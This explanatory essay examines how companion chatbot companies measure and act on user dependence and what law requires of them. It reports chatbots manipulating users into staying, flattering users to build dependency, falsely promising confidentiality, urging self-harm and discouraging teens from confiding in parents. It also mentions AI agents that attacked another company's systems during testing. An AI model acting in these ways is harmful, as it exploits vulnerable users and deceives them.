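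Breaking the results down by group makes the effect obvious. With 10,000 flagged users on each version, a gain of 8 points is about 13 standard errors. In a test a tenth of the size, the same gain would still be about four standard errors, but the overall gain would be no bigger than its standard error.

A lopsided gain is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove harm. Isolated people might come back because the feature flatters them, or people in despair might come back because it gives them better answers. The company could ask flagged users of both versions how well they sleep, whether they can control their use and how much time they spend with other people. It could then use the survey results as a guardrail metric, releasing the change only if they don't get worse.

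A guardrail works only if enough users answer the survey. If 20% of flagged users report losing control of their use, the company needs about 2,900 answers per version for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 23%. If it surveyed all users instead, and 3.1% of them had problematic use, as on Facebook, it would need about 20,000 answers per version to detect a rise to 3.6%. A small company therefore learns very little from finding no significant harm in 200 answers.

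If the feature turns out to harm flagged users, the company could release it to everyone else and keep up to 990 of the 1,790 extra users. But vulnerable people it had failed to flag would still be exposed to the feature.

### Changing the product for everyone

Some changes would barely affect contented users. Removing the "one more thing" hook that delays goodbyes would probably let many people end conversations when they meant to, and the well-being app Flourish does not use such tactics. Other candidates for removal are the account-deletion message about shared love and the emails that Character.AI sends in the name of new characters. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people's use of the platform, describes these emails as a growth technique.

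Changing a model's personality is harder because many people may enjoy what harms a few. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) recounts that when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a less flattering model, the backlash led the company to temporarily restore GPT-4o for paying users. The paper also mentions a researcher's warning that a model built for emotional attunement can lead users to oppose its withdrawal, which makes their attachment a safety concern. That may be true of some users, but a company could use the same reasoning to dismiss any complaint as a symptom of attachment.

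A company can also add friction, meaning small obstacles that make people pause. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes friction intended to direct people's attention to their own reasoning, without simply making the chatbot unpleasant. Early ideas such as shaking text and random capital letters were rejected because they made replies hard to read. A companion app could apply the same standard by asking a user what they think about a quarrel before giving its own view.

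### Measures for flagged users

The mildest step a company can take for users it has flagged is to stop promoting its product to them. It can turn off their late-night notifications and leave them out of campaigns for virtual gifts or more expensive plans. The gambling operator that French regulators fined has promised something similar for its higher-risk customers. Turning off late-night notifications may help, since many teenagers with problematic late-night use of Instagram had opened it from a notification. It is unknown whether the same holds for chatbots.

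A company should make cancellation easy for all users, not only those it has flagged as vulnerable. If it knows that its cancellation page traps vulnerable people, it has no good reason to keep the page for anyone else, especially since it will have failed to flag many of the people the page traps.

The next step is to speak to the user. Nguyen and colleagues suggest matching the response to the behaviour. If a user keeps asking the AI to judge their feelings, it might offer several possible views instead of one verdict. If a user begins to treat the AI as their only source of support, it could encourage them to consider others. Nguyen and colleagues have not tested these responses. The second has indirect support from the experiment in which texting another student relieved loneliness and texting a chatbot did not. But in that experiment, the researchers found each student someone to text,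 which is much more help than a suggestion.

### Whether reminders and time limits work

OpenAI added break reminders to ChatGPT in August 2025. People in long sessions see a pop-up asking whether this is a good time for a break. Its two buttons are labelled "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful", so neither offers to end the conversation. The company counted these reminders among its safeguards when eight states sued it in October 2026, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

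No published trial seems to have tested break reminders or time limits in a chatbot, and OpenAI's announcement gives no figure for how many people stop chatting after seeing its pop-up. Research on other warnings gives some reason to doubt that they work. *Safety Nudges* (2026), a study of a browser extension that warns people about risks in chatbot replies, notes that interruptions can increase stress and that people become less attentive to security warnings they see repeatedly. It recommends reserving warnings for serious concerns and letting users control how often they appear. People who chat for hours every night would see break reminders most often, so they might be the quickest to ignore them.

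Session length may also be the wrong trigger. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults' views of AI dependence, suggests that frequency of use and changes in use over time indicate dependence better than session length does. Someone who opens a chatbot 40 times a day for three minutes each time spends two hours on it without having a long session.

The closest evidence on limits comes from two experiments described earlier. Self-set limits reduced social media use, and a two-week block on AI assistants slightly reduced loneliness. These results make it plausible that a limit would slightly help some chatbot users. However, people who set their own limits already want to cut down, and participants in the blocking experiment were paid volunteers.

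A company with millions of users could test reminders by withholding them from a random group for a month. It should compare the two groups' total weekly use, sleep and sense of control. Session length would be misleading, because a reminder that ends a session at midnight looks successful even if the user returns ten minutes later.

### Limits on minors

The best-known limit on a companion app is Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for people under 18, which it announced in October 2025 and said would take effect by 25 November. Fortune (2025) reports that the company first capped their chat time at two hours a day and planned to lower the cap during the transition. Character.AI also introduced age checks and promised teenagers other features, such as making videos and stories with characters.

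The announcement cited no internal safety research, according to Futurism's *Scratch That*. Karandeep Anand, then the chief executive, said only that chatbots were "not the way for entertainment" for teenagers and that there were better ways to serve them. Without measurements before and after the ban, outsiders can't tell whether it improved teenagers' lives.

Enforcement was also a problem. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* describes the platform's age restrictions as weak because a child can sign up with a false age. According to *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users*, Anand said the service had about 20 million monthly users, fewer than 10% of whom said they were under 18. A year later it had 12 million. Losing every self-declared minor would explain at most a quarter of that fall, so either many minors had claimed to be adults or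 most of the loss had other causes.

OpenAI restricts how teenagers use ChatGPT without shutting them out. It automatically moves people into a teen version if they give an age from 13 to 17 or if its software estimates that they are under 18 (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). Parents with linked accounts can set Quiet Hours. In this version, ChatGPT may not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. These rules apply whether or not a teenager shows signs of attachment. *Meta Forced to Make Massive Changes Limiting How Minors Can Use Instagram* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Meta has also agreed to limit how minors use Instagram and Facebook.

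### Harm from losing a companion

Taking a chatbot away can itself cause harm, because some people grieve for it. Users of the companion app Soulmate described its shutdown as the loss of a relationship, and some reported anxiety and trouble sleeping, according to research cited by Nguyen and colleagues. After Character.AI's ban, one teenager wrote on Reddit, "I cried over it for days" (Newser's *Teens Are Mourning Their AI Chatbots* (2025)). *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) quotes a user of GPT-4o who was "in full grief mode" and wished for a chance to say goodbye.

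These accounts come mostly from people upset enough to write about it, so they can't show how common such grief is. Many people stop using chatbots on their own. When Guingrich and Graziano followed up four weeks after their experiment, only 14 of the 65 participants given a companion chatbot had continued using it, compared with 40 of the 65 given word games. About a quarter of the Character.AI users whom Zhang and colleagues reached again after a year had stopped using chatbots. But the participants given a chatbot in the experiment had not sought one out, and neither result shows what happens when a devoted user suddenly loses access.

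Jodi Halpern, a bioethicist at the University of California, Berkeley, supported Character.AI's ban but feared that sudden separation could put some teenagers at risk of suicide. KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* reports that she asked California's health department to warn parents. The article also describes a 14-year-old boy in Florida who became despondent when his mother took away his phone, and later died by suicide. His mother came to see this as a mixture of withdrawal and grief. Halpern's concern is reasonable, although we can't separate the effect of losing the chatbot from the effect of the relationship with it on the basis of one case.

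Character.AI's ban took full effect 27 days after it was announced. The company told KQED that it had consulted experts in teenage online safety and given users lists of other forums and mental health resources. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media thought a slower withdrawal would be safer and wanted the company to connect distressed teenagers with clinicians. Gradual withdrawal seems sensible, but there is no good evidence on whether four weeks is better or worse than twelve. A company planning a similar ban could find out by randomly varying the length of the transition.

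People can also lose a companion while the app is still running. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, found that a model update could change a companion's personality so much that it no longer seemed the same, even with the account and chat history intact. One user kept reminding a character of their shared past, but it kept forgetting. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) compares this with ambiguous grief, in which a loss has no clear end. It proposes designing endings that give people some closure and help them turn towards other people.

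The risk of grief is a reason to withdraw a companion carefully and to avoid encouraging dependence. In October 2026, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) told users that the platform would close unless a suitable buyer came forward. One did, but no company can guarantee that a companion will always be available.

### How sure a company has to be

Nguyen and colleagues argue that the more intrusive a measure is, the stronger the evidence for it should be, and that automated detection alone should not justify a high-stakes step. A simple calculation shows how this might work. Let *p* be the chance that a flagged person is vulnerable, *b* the benefit of acting if they are, and *c* the harm of acting if they aren't. Acting does more good than harm on average if *pb* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*, which means

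*p* > *c* ÷ (*b* + *c*).

If turning off notifications helps a vulnerable user 20 times as much as it inconveniences anyone else, the company should do it when *p*, the probability that the user is vulnerable, is above about 5%. If offering human help does a vulnerable user four times as much good as it does harm to anyone else, the threshold is 20%. If losing access would hurt a contented user as much as it would help a vulnerable one, the threshold for removing access is 50%.

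In the last section's example, a classifier with a second check was right for 18% of the people it flagged. That would be enough to justify turning off notifications but not quite enough to justify offering help. The stricter classifier, which was right for 38%, would justify offering help but not limiting access. The values of *b* and *c* are guesses. Limiting access may also harm the vulnerable people it is meant to help, which would raise the threshold further.

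Evidence about a group can be useful even when most individual flags are wrong. Suppose a new feature raises retention by 8 percentage points among people who are at risk and by 0.1 points among everyone else, but only 18% of flagged users are at risk. Retention in the flagged group then rises by 0.18 × 8 + 0.82 × 0.1, or about 1.5 points. With 10,000 flagged users on each version, that is more than 2.5 standard errors. A company therefore can't reasonably refuse to compare groups just because its flags are too unreliable to act on individually.

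Age-based limits avoid part of the problem because they require a company to estimate someone's age but not to judge their state of mind. Mistakes are also easier to correct. eWeek's *OpenAI Just Changed How ChatGPT Works for Teens* reports that adults wrongly placed in the teen version can leave it by verifying their age. It is hard to imagine what document could prove that someone isn't dependent on a chatbot.

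### When profit becomes exploitation

The case that a company has a duty to act, and isn't merely being generous, rests on an argument about exploitation:

1. The company knows that some of its users are vulnerable in a way that makes them more likely to stay or pay.
2. It earns more from them because of that vulnerability than it would if they could leave as easily as other people.
3. The arrangement is bad for these users or unfair to them.
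4. The company could change it at a reasonable cost.
5. Knowingly profiting from someone's vulnerability under these conditions is exploitation, and it is wrong.

A company that carries on regardless is therefore exploiting these users.

The first premise can hold even if the company doesn't know who the affected users are. A result like the 8-point gain gives it enough information about the group to justify looking further. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that training chatbots to keep people coming back was risky, and that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Foreseeing that a kind of product may hurt people doesn't show that a particular feature is doing so, but it is a good reason to check.

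The second premise excludes a lot of ordinary business. Funeral directors earn their living from bereaved people, and few people think this is exploitation in itself. A lonely man who pays $10 a month for a companion chatbot he enjoys and could easily give up may just be buying something he likes. A company could estimate how much of its income the premise covers by giving a random group of users one-click cancellation and a chatbot that never tries to keep them talking when they say goodbye. The income it lost from that group would come largely from people who had found it hard to leave, although some might have forgotten to cancel.

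The third premise is the most open to dispute. The average effect of chatbots on loneliness appears small, and some people benefit. The evidence of harm is stronger for people who say they want to stop using them and can't. An arrangement can also be unfair even when both sides gain from it. A driver stranded in the desert is better off paying $5,000 for a tow than staying there, but most people would still say the tow-truck owner exploited her.

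A company might dispute the fourth premise by saying it can't afford to change. This is a serious objection for a business like Character.AI, which was losing money on its average user. But if the only obstacle is that the company depends on income from people who can't leave, accepting the excuse would leave the worst offenders with the least duty to change.

The argument is convincing against tactics that work mainly on people who are already attached, such as the message about shared love. It gives much less reason to object to a flat subscription that is easy to cancel. Someone could accept the first four premises and reject the fifth, on the view that a company owes its customers only honesty and the product they paid for. But few people would accept what this view implies, which is that a casino does nothing wrong by sending genuine offers of free bets to a customer it knows is addicted.

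### Objections

Adults may choose attachments that other people find strange. OpenAI's staff argued about this in 2020, when Replika was using the company's technology. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Krueger and others thought the arrangement was risky, while some colleagues thought adults should be allowed to do what they wanted. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that calling someone "overreliant" can impose a view of how people ought to seek comfort.

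This is a good objection to restricting adults' access, but most of the milder measures restrict only the company. A woman who loves her AI companion can go on loving it after the company removes the messages that plead with her to stay. Someone who repeatedly deletes and reinstalls an app has also made a choice, and the company should at least not obstruct it.

Some isolated users benefit from chatbots, and a crude limit would take that benefit away. Nguyen and colleagues cite research in which users credited companions with easing their loneliness and suicidal thoughts. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, Ambrose (2026) opposes blanket bans for children because they cut children off from useful tools. She prefers parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented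 harms. These possible benefits are a reason to measure effects separately for isolated users and to be slow to limit access. They don't justify making the product hard to leave, since a conversation can comfort people without the app making them feel guilty when it ends.

Users who lose access may also move to a worse app. If a share *s* of users switch to a rival that does *k* times as much harm, and the rest stop using companions, a limit reduces total harm only if *s* × *k* is less than 1. If the rival is twice as harmful, total harm rises when more than half of the users switch. The gap between apps can be large, since the worst of the five companion apps tested was over four times as likely as the best to answer a goodbye with manipulation. It is unclear how many of Character.AI's teenagers went elsewhere. Competition is therefore a strong reason for caution about limits and for rules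 that cover every app. Milder measures are less likely to drive users away, because few people would leave an app for accepting their goodbye.

Detection also threatens privacy, because it may require software to read intimate conversations. Nguyen and colleagues recommend collecting as little data as possible and giving users some control over it. A company can base guardrails on surveys of volunteers and notification settings on usage logs. If it does analyse messages, it can delete the resulting flags soon afterwards and keep them from its sales staff.

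Character.AI's bankruptcy shows that such promises last only as long as the company that makes them. During testing by consumer groups, one of its chatbots posed as a therapist and said, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me" (Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*). The company later offered users' conversations for sale or licence. State attorneys general objected that the data included chat histories from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors (Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). The bidder that wanted the data, a company backed by an investment firm, won the consumer platform in December (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*).

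A chat history is already sensitive, and a label marking its author as emotionally dependent would make it more useful to anyone who wanted to exploit that person. The safest approach is to delete such labels once they have served their purpose, so that they cannot pass to a future owner.

Finally, companies may avoid measuring harm because the results could be used against them. Meta's internal surveys became evidence in court, and a company that never asks its users about sleep or control has no such documents to disclose. It could therefore look better than a company that measures honestly. Still, ignorance is a poor moral defence when a company has reason to suspect a problem and could easily check. Giving independent researchers access to data would make it harder for a company to hide bad results, but the company would have to agree to this first.

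In the spring of 2025, OpenAI's investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and, because the law required it, child exploitation material. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the investigators were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

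## What the law asks of a company that knows

A company that measures its users' dependence creates records that may later become evidence in court. In American civil cases, each side can demand the other's relevant documents before trial, including surveys, A/B test results and staff messages. Several kinds of claim depend on what a company knew about a danger or would have found out with reasonable care. So a company that never checks can still lose, although the people suing it will have less evidence to show a jury.

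### How usage data becomes evidence

To win a negligence claim, a person has to prove that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused an injury. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed a famous test of carelessness, which is whether a company left out a precaution even though

*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* is the probability of an injury without it and *L* is the size of the loss.

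The feature in the last section kept 1,790 extra users, 800 of whom the company had flagged as possibly vulnerable. If each extra user is worth $150, removing the feature costs about $270,000. The company should then remove it if it expects the feature to cause even one $500,000 injury. Juries rarely do this calculation, but the plaintiff's lawyers would learn from the company's own test what the precaution would have cost.

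Product liability law covers defective designs and failures to warn. In many states, a person who claims a design was defective must show that a safer, practical alternative existed. An A/B test can help, because the version the company rejected is an alternative it had already built and tried on thousands of people. Records of ignored warnings can also raise the damages. In California, a jury can add punitive damages if there is clear and convincing evidence that a company consciously disregarded people's safety.

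Consumer protection law covers deceptive and unfair business practices. Lawyers can show deception by comparing a company's public statements with its internal data. OpenAI has pledged not to optimise ChatGPT for time spent, so an internal target for minutes per user would be stronger evidence of deception than its known target for daily users. Under federal law, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. Someone who has deleted and reinstalled an app five times has a decent argument that they couldn't avoid the injury, and the company's logs would be evidence for it.

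Usage data is much weaker evidence of causation. Suppose 20 in 1,000 users of an old version develop a serious sleep problem, compared with 30 in 1,000 users of a new one. The new version accounts for 10 of the 30 cases, but nobody can tell which 10. If *R* is the risk with the new version divided by the risk with the old one, the chance that the new version caused a particular case is

(*R* − 1) ÷ *R*.

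Here *R* is 1.5 and the chance is one in three. A person who sues for an injury must show that the product more likely than not caused it, so without other evidence they would need an *R* above 2. The small average effects on loneliness that researchers have found are unlikely to reach that level. A state that sues over deceptive practices usually doesn't have to prove that any particular person was harmed, so evidence about groups is far more useful to it.

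### The verdict against Meta and Google

On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found against Meta and Google in a lawsuit brought by a 20-year-old woman known as KGM over her childhood use of Instagram and YouTube. The University of Sydney's *Meta and Google just lost a landmark social media addiction case* (2026) reports that the jury found a design defect that made the platforms addictive. KGM said she had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and had once spent 16 hours on Instagram in a day. The jury awarded her $3 million in compensation, 70% from Meta and 30% from Google, and another $3 million in punitive damages. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial.

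KGM's lawyers used Meta's internal research on teenagers to argue that the company knew about the danger. They also had a YouTube memo that reportedly described "viewer addiction" as a goal. The defence concentrated on causation. Meta argued that KGM had faced serious difficulties before she used social media, and YouTube's lawyer pointed out that her medical records contained no mention of an addiction to YouTube. The jury was evidently not persuaded, but these objections are reasonable, and another jury could accept them in a different plaintiff's case.

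The companies also relied on Section 230, a federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The judge told jurors to treat how a platform delivers content as separate from the content itself. Section 230 will probably protect chatbot companies less than it protects social media companies, because the chatbot companies' own models write the replies. Meta and Google said they would appeal. The case was the first of more than 20 planned test trials, which lawyers use to gauge how juries react to similar claims, and its outcome doesn't bind the others.

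A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had found that Meta made misleading statements and used unconscionable practices that exploited children's vulnerability and inexperience. The penalty was $375 million, more than 60 times KGM's award. New Mexico could count thousands of separate violations rather than one person's injury, as in KGM's case.

### Meta's settlement with the states

In August 2026, less than ten days into another trial in Oakland, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) puts the total at up to $17.1 billion, while Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) puts it at about $18 billion over ten years. By Meta's figures, about $12.7 billion is certain, and the other $5.3 billion depends on YouTube and TikTok accepting similar limits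 and making matching payments. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing, so the settlement doesn't establish that its products harmed anyone.

Most of the terms last ten years and apply to users under 18. Teenagers get a combined limit of two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram, which they can remove only with a parent's permission. Meta will block them from most features between midnight and 6 a.m. by default. It will also show them a prompt after every 15 minutes of continuous use and when they reach 60 and 90 minutes in a day.

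Because these measures depend on age, they do nothing for a 19-year-old who can't stop.

Direct messages are exempt from the time limit and the night block so that teenagers can stay in touch with friends and family. A chatbot company could not copy that exemption, because its whole product is messages. Infinite scroll is also still allowed, as Jennifer King of Stanford told Bansal and Hendrix.

An independent auditor will check Meta's compliance, with access to its staff, raw data and internal documents. The auditor can report concerns directly to a committee of attorneys general. If the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta has to write a plan to correct it, but the auditor's recommendations are otherwise non-binding. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, thinks the states will have to keep the reports confidential. If so, parents and researchers may never learn whether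 the time limit improved anyone's sleep. The settlement does not end lawsuits by individuals and school districts.

### Lawsuits against chatbot companies

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was the first major legal test for companion apps. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed most of her claims to proceed. Conway treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output as speech, although she let the company argue that its users have a right to receive that output.

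Conway was deciding only whether the case could continue, so she had to assume that Garcia's factual claims were true. The companies settled in January 2026, and the case formally ended in October, according to Jones. No jury heard the evidence and no appeals court reviewed the ruling. Other judges may find its reasoning useful, but they don't have to follow it.

Kentucky sued Character.AI in the same month as the settlement. The state's attorney general, Russell Coleman, alleges that the products "were designed to entice children in a manner that prioritizes engagement over child wellbeing". *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* (Horwitz, 2026) describes an unredacted version of the lawsuit that Coleman filed in October. The lawsuit cites an email that a user sent to the company's help centre in March 2025, reporting that a chatbot had told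 them to throw themselves off a bridge. If the email is genuine, the company had been told about this kind of failure, though one email can't show how common it was. The circumstances of the chats that Kentucky cites are also unclear. Character.AI has said it prioritises its users' safety.

Eight states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Florida had sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the main allegation is that the company called its products safe when they were harmful. The states also cite sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI worked to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependency.

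Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports Arizona's allegation that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling parents or friends. It also reports Idaho's allegation that OpenAI's revenues "have come at great cost to the public". OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would continue to improve it. All the incidents may predate the teen version that OpenAI released in August, but a later improvement wouldn't settle whether the company's earlier statements were misleading.

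The states would need more than examples of flattery to prove the claim about dependency, because a model can become sycophantic without anyone intending it. OpenAI's A/B tests would be better evidence, particularly if they showed that managers knew why people were coming back. California's own suit against OpenAI, filed in November, centres instead on AI agents that attacked another company's systems during testing (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026).

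### What companion-chatbot laws require

California and New York have passed laws specifically about companion chatbots.

| | California (SB 243) | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | January 2026 | November 2025 |
| Talk of suicide or self-harm | Publish and follow a protocol that includes referral to crisis services | Have a protocol for detecting it and referring users to crisis services |
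| Notice that the chatbot is not human | If a reasonable person could be misled, and always for known minors | At the start and at least every three hours |
| Break reminders | At least every three hours, for known minors | None |
| Enforcement | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day |

Neither law requires a company to look for loneliness or emotional dependence. Someone who talks to a companion for two hours every night, has stopped seeing friends and never mentions suicide would trigger none of the crisis measures. Even if they were 15, they might never see a reminder that is due after three hours of continuous use.

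An early draft of California's SB 243 would have restricted unpredictable rewards and other ways of increasing engagement, but legislators removed that part. They returned to the subject in SB 300, which cleared an Assembly committee in August 2026. According to *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026), the bill was meant to prevent manipulative engagement techniques and the fostering of emotional dependence. Such a rule would come closer to addressing the problem of retention signals because it covers how a company designs its product, not only how it responds in an emergency.

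### Whether EU law protects lonely users

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities. The ban applies if

1. a system exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation;
2. its aim or effect is to distort the person's behaviour materially; and
3. this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

A company can break the rule without intending to, because an effect is enough. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

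Loneliness alone does not qualify a person for protection under the ban. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the ban do not count it as a specific social or economic situation, because anyone can be lonely. The ban could still protect a lonely 14-year-old because of age, and it might protect someone with severe depression because of disability. It probably would not protect a healthy 40-year-old who has just lost her husband, even if she were at greater risk than either of them. The guidelines aren't binding on courts, but companies and regulators are likely to follow them until the EU's Court of Justice rules on the question.

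The same article of the Act also bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that impair people's ability to make an informed decision, whether or not they belong to a protected group. A chatbot that tries to make users feel guilty every time they say goodbye could plausibly fall under this ban. A regulator would still have to show that the technique made people do something they otherwise wouldn't have done and that significant harm was likely. Staying for another minute and a half is too trivial to count as significant harm, so the case would have to rest on effects over months, for which there is little evidence.

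### When a dependence score is health data

If a company scores how dependent each user is, privacy law may treat the score as sensitive. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the use of data that reveals something about a person's physical or mental health. Of the several exceptions, the most realistic for a commercial chatbot is the user's explicit consent.

The Court of Justice has interpreted sensitive data broadly. In 2022 it ruled that the restrictions can apply to facts a reader has to infer, such as sexual orientation from a partner's name. In 2024 it ruled that an online order for pharmacy medicines is health data even though the customer may be buying them for someone else. It has also held that the protection applies even if the revealed information is wrong. A company therefore can't avoid these rules by pointing out that only 18% of its flags are right.

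A flag for suicidal intent or psychosis is almost certainly health data under this approach. A loneliness score might not be, since loneliness isn't an illness. A dependence score falls between the two. It is more likely to count as health data if the company calculates it from signs of distress, lost sleep and loss of control, or uses it to predict a disorder. Renaming the score "loyalty" wouldn't change its legal status if it still revealed the same information.

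The United States has no comparable general law, and its main medical privacy law covers healthcare providers and insurers but usually not chatbot companies. Some states go further. Washington's My Health My Data Act covers health information that a company infers by algorithm from other data, and requires companies to get a person's signed authorisation before selling it.

Mills reports that in 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined the maker of the companion app Replika €5 million, partly for lacking a sufficient legal basis for processing emotional data.

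Negligence law gives companies a reason to look for danger, while privacy law restricts how they can do it. Surveys of volunteers and safety checks that users have agreed to can often satisfy both. But the people who refuse to take part may include many of those at greatest risk, and no privacy rule can solve that problem.

### The sale of Character.AI's records

Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reports that Character.AI's bankruptcy sale would include chat histories, IP addresses, location-related data and internal risk scores for users the company had flagged. It is unclear what the scores measure, and some may concern users who broke the rules rather than users in danger. Either way, a buyer would get the company's private judgements about people along with their conversations.

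Those people had received conflicting information about privacy. *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) describes a filing by the US Trustee's office, the part of the Justice Department that oversees bankruptcies. When users asked the chatbot whether their chats were private, it told them it wouldn't share anything without their permission. But Character.AI's privacy policy, which the office called "ambiguous", allowed the company to transfer personal information if it sold the business. The company had updated the policy on 1 July 2026, when it was already looking for a buyer.

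A bankruptcy court can approve a sale that would break a privacy promise only after an independent ombudsman is appointed and the court considers whether the sale would violate other laws. The US Trustee appointed Lucy Thomson as ombudsman on 18 November.

Two days earlier, Character.AI had signed a contract to sell the platform for $10 million to Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a company three days old. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, reports that the contract required a court order letting users' chats move without anyone's further consent and protecting the buyer from liability for past conversations. Character.AI's promises to the buyer about privacy consents and age checks expired when the sale closed, and the buyer promised nothing about what it would do afterwards. Oregon's attorney general objected that the buyer would not have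 to honour users' requests to delete their data, according to *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* (Duncan, 2026).

According to Dupré, a judge made the company reveal that an investment firm, Octave Advisors, was behind the bid. When the auction ended in December, Character.AI said that under-18s' accounts and data would not transfer, and denied that this was a sale to a data buyer. It argued in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* that user information has to move with the platform so that people can keep their characters and chat histories.

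Excluding under-18s is an improvement, but it leaves gaps. The states had objected to selling any chats that people wrote as minors. The company's statement refers to the accounts of under-18 users, which may not cover someone who confided in a character at 15 and is now 19. The exclusion would also miss children who gave a false age when they signed up.

The company's argument about continuity has some merit, because blocking the transfer could take a companion away from people who are deeply attached to it. A better solution is to ask customers, so that those who want to keep their companion could agree and the company could delete everyone else's conversations. Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Smalley that customers should at least have to opt in.

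Even deleting users' chats may not fully remove their data, because Character.AI trained its models on the chats and is selling the models too. The states have asked the court to exclude models trained on certain sensitive data from the sale. Jones points to earlier cases in which the Federal Trade Commission made companies destroy such models, including one against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, which had collected data from children under 13. The court has scheduled a hearing on the sale for 7 and 8 December 2026. The ombudsman must report before the company can sell any assets, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026).

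### Arguments over a statutory duty of care

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) calls on Congress to impose on chatbot companies a duty of care towards minors. Companies would have to take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harms, test their products for safety and publish the results. No federal law specifically requires any of this for chatbots, but gambling operators in Britain and France already have to look for customers at risk.

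Lawsuits compensate people only after an injury, and a bankrupt company may have little left to pay them. Voluntary safeguards can disappear when they become expensive. Americans for Responsible Innovation also argues that commercial incentives encourage the wrong behaviour, citing leaked documents about Meta training chatbots to message users first to "improve re-engagement and user retention". Phillips, in *The Ticker Tape*, similarly argues that companion services amount to experimenting on people without their consent. This fairly describes some A/B tests, in which a company tries out a clingier personality on users without telling them. The argument is less persuasive for a test of button colours, so a sensible law would focus on changes that could plausibly cause harm.

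The most serious objection in the United States is free speech. The First Amendment protects the right to receive speech as well as to produce it, even when the speech may be bad for someone. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to children. A rule that stopped AI companions from telling adults "I missed you" would restrict particular words, and a court might well reject it for the same reason.

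Courts could also block compulsory safety reports. In 2024 a federal appeals court upheld an order blocking part of a California law that made companies assess whether their services might expose children to harmful material. The court thought this requirement probably forced companies to express opinions on controversial questions. A requirement to publish measured facts, such as the share of users who report losing control of their use, should be easier to defend.

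Conway's ruling suggests one way to avoid the problem: regulate a product's design and not the ideas it expresses. A duty that covered late-night notifications, obstacles to cancellation and unpredictable rewards would leave users free to have almost any conversation they wanted. The distinction is harder to apply to training, because rewarding a model for return visits changes the content of its responses.

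A vague duty could also make companies too cautious. If any conversation about suicide might lead to a lawsuit, the safest choice for a company is to refuse to discuss it, even with someone who has nobody else to tell. Companies might demand identity documents from everyone to find out who is a minor. Legislators could limit both problems by protecting companies that follow specified practices, though a fixed list would go out of date quickly.

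People also disagree about how much a company has to know before the duty applies. If the duty requires actual knowledge of a danger, a company can avoid it by not running the survey. A duty to prevent reasonably foreseeable harm is better because it covers what a careful company would have discovered. But a company that measures honestly would still have the most damaging documents. Congress could remove that disadvantage by requiring all large chatbot companies to ask a random sample of users the same questions about sleep, control and contact with other people.
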